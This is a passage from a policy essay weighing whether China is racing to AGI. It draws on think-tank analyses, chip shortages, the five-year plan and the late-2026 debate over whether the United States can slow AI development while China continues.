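| The state accepts more risk for speed | Weaker safety checks so that models come out sooner | Security assessments before public release, but no binding limit on training |

A country can meet one test without meeting the others. A government could fund AGI research for decades, much as it funds nuclear fusion, without thinking that the first to succeed would gain a lasting advantage. It could also believe in such an advantage but lack the chips to pursue it.

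The answer also depends on whose behaviour is in question. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to decide first which AGI they mean, and whose views. DeepSeek's founder could be racing to AGI while officials in Beijing pursue something else. ChinaTalk calls people "AGI-pilled" only if they expect AI to surpass humans at essentially all relevant mental work within years rather than decades, and think this justifies very large investments.

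### Growth through diffusion

Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk, dispute that there is a race in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see today's models as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of major investment in a "Manhattan-type" project, a reference to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

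Their best evidence is that after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models close to the Western frontier in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption even harder through AI+. A leadership that wanted AGI first would probably have responded by putting more money into the laboratories. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that the leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. That claim needs only a small amendment after the five-year plan, which includes an instruction to explore AGI but does not make it a target.

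Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, reached the same view a few months earlier in *China's AI Strategy* (2025). He relies mainly on the April 2025 Politburo session but also cites the legislature's 2024 meeting. Some delegates had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but by 2024 most saw AGI as a distant goal with little connection to China's economic situation.

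Rinehart also repeats a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University put to a panel on the AI competition: why had AI not done more to destabilise relations between the United States and China? If Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy, Krejsa reasoned, he should find even a slim American lead nearly intolerable. Rinehart takes the calm as a sign that Chinese leaders care more about adoption. That is plausible, but a government that believed the laboratories might also stay calm if it had no good way to stop the United States.

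Loke added an argument based on openness in a contribution to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Xi put the sharing of AI at the centre of his July speech, and Loke reads this as an implicit rejection of the idea that a few months' lead at the frontier is decisive. A government that thought such a lead was decisive would hardly want its companies to give their best models away.

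Loke's argument has two weaknesses. First, a country that is behind loses less by publishing its models, because the leader already has better ones. Second, China's openness may have limits. Graylin and colleagues note July reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that the authorities were considering restrictions on foreign access to China's most capable models, though laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference said they had felt no pressure to close their models. If Beijing does impose restrictions, the argument will be much weaker.

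### AGI at the centre

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI is a top priority for the Party's technology planners. In his view, China's strategy has two inseparable parts: frontier breakthroughs, which would give the country general AI that no foreign government controls, and diffusion, which brings in money and political support along the way. If he is right, evidence that Beijing wants AI in factories doesn't show whether it is racing to AGI, because a state pursuing AGI would want the same thing.

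Johnson therefore has to rely on other evidence, mostly national and local programmes. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's "uncharted zones". In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a general AI contest that drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui co-hosted another with more than 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on five branches of general AI, including embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence.

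These programmes show that general AI has official sponsors in several parts of the country, but they are much weaker evidence that it is a national priority. Both provincial contests were for "innovation application", and Anhui reserved some of its subsidies for winning projects that moved to the province, which is how local governments promote most industries. Johnson also treats support for large models and agents as support for AGI, a standard under which any government that promotes chatbots is pursuing AGI. Johnson concludes that the State Council's AI+ policy in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although the State Council did not use that term.

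In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) at CSET collect statements from senior Chinese scientists who think it unwise to rely on language models alone to reach general AI. They find that government planning also favors pursuing several routes. An analyst who looks only for enormous language-model projects could therefore miss much of what China is doing.

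One of the alternative routes runs through ordinary use. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes a city that is putting AI to work in science, services and industry, and argues that this exposure to real-world problems helps China towards general AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) likewise treats data from deployment as an input to better models. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has explained how such a loop might work with robots, in an interview quoted by Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*:

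1. A model learns to handle language and images and to judge what is happening in the physical world.
2. Engineers connect it to hands and feet.
3. It predicts what an action will do, then acts.
4. The result comes back as a training signal, and the model changes.

If intelligence depends on this kind of experience, China's factories and robot makers give it an advantage, and AI+ is partly an AGI policy. But a robot sorting parcels in Wuhan adds little if AGI comes mainly from models that write code and do AI research. Chinese researchers themselves disagree about this. American Affairs contrasts start-ups such as Moonshot, which want to reach AGI by scaling language models, with supporters of embodied AI, who tend to think that scaling will not produce it.

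Some Chinese experts have more basic doubts. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, who complains that people generalise from isolated successes and then promise too much. A varied research programme may therefore reflect doubt as much as determination, since a state unsure which route will work, or when, has good reason to spend a little on each.

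### Several races at once

Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, thinks the question is too narrow. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, he said Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry are competing in several other races, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

One way to use limited chips more efficiently is quantization, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter but only about 50 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on far fewer chips. According to Brookings, Moonshot has found a way to apply quantization during training as well as afterwards.

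On adoption, Chan points to foreign companies as well as Chinese ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and by early 2026 developers had uploaded to Hugging Face more new models built on Chinese base models than on American ones. On physical products, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have released a handset whose assistant operates apps by itself, though such phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat.

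Chan's account explains the range of Chinese activity better than either of the other two. But efficiency is a doubtful example of a race separate from the one to AGI. A laboratory that halves the compute needed for training can use the rest to train a more capable model, as a company short of chips would do if it were racing to AGI. Adoption and robotics are easier to distinguish from a race to AGI, because they use engineers and chips that could have gone to frontier training.

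Interviews in Shanghai in July 2026 partly support Chan. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company that defines AGI this way could see little difference between pursuing it and selling office software.

### How two people can read the same facts differently

In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. They agree on most of the facts.

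| Fact | The Believer | The Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| In 2023 the Politburo called for attention to 通用人工智能 | Everyone was discussing AGI after ChatGPT, so the leaders must have been too | *People's Daily* soon explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, and placed it at an early stage |
| Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan over five years | The state is backing its words with money | This is $28 billion a year, and some of it is for drones, biomanufacturing and new materials |
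| No Chinese company had a cluster of 100,000 chips | Export controls prevented it | China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them, because no investor believed in AGI enough to pool them |
| A state fund raised $47 billion for chipmaking | China is going all in | Ordinary economic or military aims would justify the same fund |
| Regulators made companies wait months to release chatbots | Leaders who fear powerful AI must believe it is possible | A government in a race would not hold up its own companies |

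ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It found no central AGI project and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, had said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismissed this as diplomacy, and that reading is hard to rule out.

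Some of the Skeptic's evidence is now out of date. No major start-up with a known valuation was then worth more than $3.3 billion, which seemed to show that Chinese investors did not believe in AGI. By late 2026, investors valued Moonshot and DeepSeek at tens of billions of dollars each. The Believer had also predicted that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips once it had the chips, and the NDRC now reports one.

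The points about the state have held up better. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically concentrating resources while changing their public tone. Investors have moved partly in that direction. The government has endorsed general AI in half a sentence and allowed state companies to buy small stakes in DeepSeek, which is well short of a radical change.

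### Choice or a shortage of chips?

All of this evidence comes from a country without enough good chips, which makes it hard to interpret. Beijing may favour applications because it thinks they matter most, or because it can't compete at the frontier. If it's the latter, its priorities could change quickly once the shortage ends.

Chinese executives often blame the shortage. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's, which forced Chinese companies to concentrate on their current projects. People from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said much the same that week. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that one analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. That suspicion is a reason to discount their pessimism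 a little, and it also suggests that they saw their own government as partly responsible for the shortage.

The state's preference for applications predates the main chip controls, so they cannot have created it. In 2017, five years before the controls, the State Council told officials to stay oriented toward application. In those years, according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, Beijing prioritised facial recognition, driverless cars and industrial automation, while a much-publicised AI "megaproject" of about $300 million ended up funding dozens of small research projects. But few governments took AGI seriously before ChatGPT, so the early record is a poor guide to what China's leaders would do with plentiful chips today.

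China also has reasons unrelated to chips for wanting AI applications. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) lists a shrinking and ageing population, weak demand at home and poverty outside the big cities. A country running short of workers has a use for robots whether or not it can train the world's best model. But youth unemployment is also high, at 19 per cent in August 2026, and a government worried about jobless graduates has to be careful about automating their work.

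Qian, who calls the government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", argues that choice and constraint have shaped each other. If AGI depended mainly on computing power, Chinese laboratories would have little chance of winning a race to build it. They therefore have an incentive to develop theories in which robots, factories and physical data matter more, and in which AGI arrives late enough for China's chips to improve. Scientists can still hold such theories sincerely.

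The explanations would be easier to separate if good chips became plentiful.

| What to watch | If applications are a choice | If the shortage explains them |
|---|---|---|
| State money | Stays spread across many industries | Moves to a few very large training projects |
| Chips that officials allocate | Go to cheap computing for factories, hospitals and schools | Go first to frontier laboratories |
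| National targets | Adoption and productivity stay on top | AGI gets a budget, a deadline and a lead institution |
| Embodied AI | Keeps its support, since the workforce is still ageing | Loses money and people to larger language models |
| Private laboratories | Train larger models | Train larger models |

Observers could easily misread the last row. A burst of huge training runs would show what laboratories such as DeepSeek had always wanted, but very little about the state. If Qian is right, China would build bigger language models while continuing to support robots, because people who have built careers on a theory don't give it up as soon as chips get cheaper.

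Beijing refused most of the licensed H200s, which scarcity alone cannot explain. This is the closest thing to a real test of whether China is racing to AGI, but it is imperfect because Beijing was also refusing to depend on an American supplier. A large supply of good Chinese chips would allow a better test, but it may not exist before the end of the decade.

Access to foreign data centres also eases China's shortage of computing power, which Graylin and colleagues call "a managed condition rather than a crisis". China's priorities therefore took shape under a real but partial shortage.

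On present evidence, the shortage explains the behaviour of the laboratories better than that of the state, which turned good chips away.

### How different is the American plan?

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute questions the usual contrast between an America racing to AGI and a China spreading useful tools in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the five-year plan and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and diffusion, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks.

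The language is similar too. The American plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", while China's leaders want to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Chorzempa sees the biggest difference in the role of the state. Washington mostly wants to remove rules that it thinks slow companies down, whereas Beijing wants to help build the chips, computing networks and data markets that companies will need.

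Much of the debate mistakenly compares American companies with the Chinese government. America appears to be racing because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic predict AGI within a few years, while China appears not to be because its ministries write about steel furnaces. The difference is smaller when governments are compared with governments and companies with companies. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe the Trump administration as more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor, and think tanks were still urging Washington to set up a Manhattan Project for it. In China, Liang sounds much like an American founder. The largest remaining difference is that American companies spend far more on AI.

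Some Chinese academics describe the contest in all-or-nothing terms. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports on an article by Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, who warns that losing could deprive China of its technological sovereignty and even weaken its position over Taiwan. Huang wants strong backing for open-source AI and "unconventional" ways of funding talent. He also wants to move basic research from state universities to leading companies, because he believes the universities' rigid performance measures stifle creativity.

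This is good evidence that some people in Chinese policy circles believe in a decisive contest, but poor evidence that the leadership does. Huang published the article on a research institute's social media account, and he complains in it that China has not organised itself to win. Other scholars disagree with him about the stakes. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst and considers China's AI industry more resilient. Qian reports that Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, has said that getting AI to everyone matters more for China than the grand narrative of AGI.

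### How views shifted in the second half of 2026

For years, several Western experts insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled". By late September 2026, Thompson, an American journalist who had just interviewed a dozen specialists, found that this certainty was weakening. Two of the reasons were the leaked transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting and a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help.

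Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called his view an outlier. He said these companies see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American laboratories and borrow the solutions. By November this view was less unusual. jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies were becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but think much less about artificial superintelligence. Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

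Part of the shift may come from Western analysts noticing work already under way. Qian gives two examples. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. It also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. American researchers would probably call both early steps towards recursive self-improvement. Neither organisation used that term, and the Shanghai institute presented its research as a contribution to AI+.

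Counting mentions of AGI is an unreliable way to judge China's intentions. State-backed researchers have a reason to describe ambitious work in the government's preferred terms, because they need to justify their funding. The absence of the term is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they aren't pursuing AGI. Companies also use the term to attract investors, so its presence may not show much either.

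Assessments of the state have changed less. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care most about, but that Xi sees it as a technology that enables a huge number of industries. Paul Triolo returned from Shanghai convinced that Chinese thinking on safety had changed substantially in a year, and called Xi's remarks there groundbreaking. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, found that regulators were still focused on information security and that laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance. Both may be right, since Triolo spent much of his time with evaluators and safety institutes. But Graylin's findings bear more directly on the fourth test of racing, because developers decide how much testing to do beyond what the law requires. Several of his contacts said that laboratories short of chips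 are more likely to cut corners.

### "We can't slow down because China won't"

The debate became urgent in September, when American politicians answered calls for a slower pace by pointing to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

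Thompson sets out the underlying argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't do so unless China slows down too, and that because China won't, America can't either.

The claim that China won't slow down has the most support. In mid-September China's Foreign Ministry said in a one-sentence reply to the American calls that it saw no reason for a pause and would continue "open and inclusive" development, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. In early December senior Chinese scientists rejected a pause at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI and lectured to the Politburo in 2018. Gong Ke told the same forum that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

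Gao and Gong qualified their refusal. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted the law to require companies to report incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. Gao's restrictions and Amodei's limit differ, but they would cover some of the same systems. Although the headline calls them leaders, Gao and Gong are advisers, and their remarks do not bind the government.

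The claim that America can't slow down alone is much weaker, because American companies can evidently slow somewhat while China carries on. Kanchwala reports that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both say their companies slowed internal development in recent months, though Altman added that this did real harm to OpenAI's competitive position.

How much American laboratories can slow down depends on the size of their lead. VandeHei puts it at about half a year, while in May Liang estimated it at 12 to 18 months. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and work at half speed for four months, while Chinese laboratories continue as before. The Americans make two months' progress and the Chinese four, so the lead falls to four months. The actual loss might be smaller, because fast followers learn from the leader's published work and its models' output, and they have less to copy when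 the leader slows.

Opponents of a slowdown reasonably reply that if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could become impossible to close, and a country that had given up two of those months might regret it. The argument therefore depends on whether being first is decisive. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin identifies the same assumption behind Washington's policy of moving as fast as possible while denying China chips, and warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding could do more harm than the threat it is meant to address.

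Sheehan told Thompson he agrees that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would be safer if both held back. But he doubts that superintelligence would give either a "decisive strategic advantage". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan says that specialists in nuclear security find this hard to believe. If they are right, coming second would be less dangerous, and each country has less reason to race.

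Some people in China make a similar argument about the United States. Chinese experts quoted by Qi regard both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as attempts to contain China. People Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. Officials in each country can therefore cite the other's behaviour to justify their own.

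China's refusal to slow down is weak evidence that it is racing to AGI, because a government that wanted only better factories and hospitals would also refuse, especially if the request came from a rival that restricts its access to chips. The evidence does support the conclusion that China won't hold back on its own or because American executives ask. No one has tested whether it would accept a specific limit that also bound the United States. The September agreement on AI incidents would be a natural place to start, but Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it at the Shenzhen summit in November.
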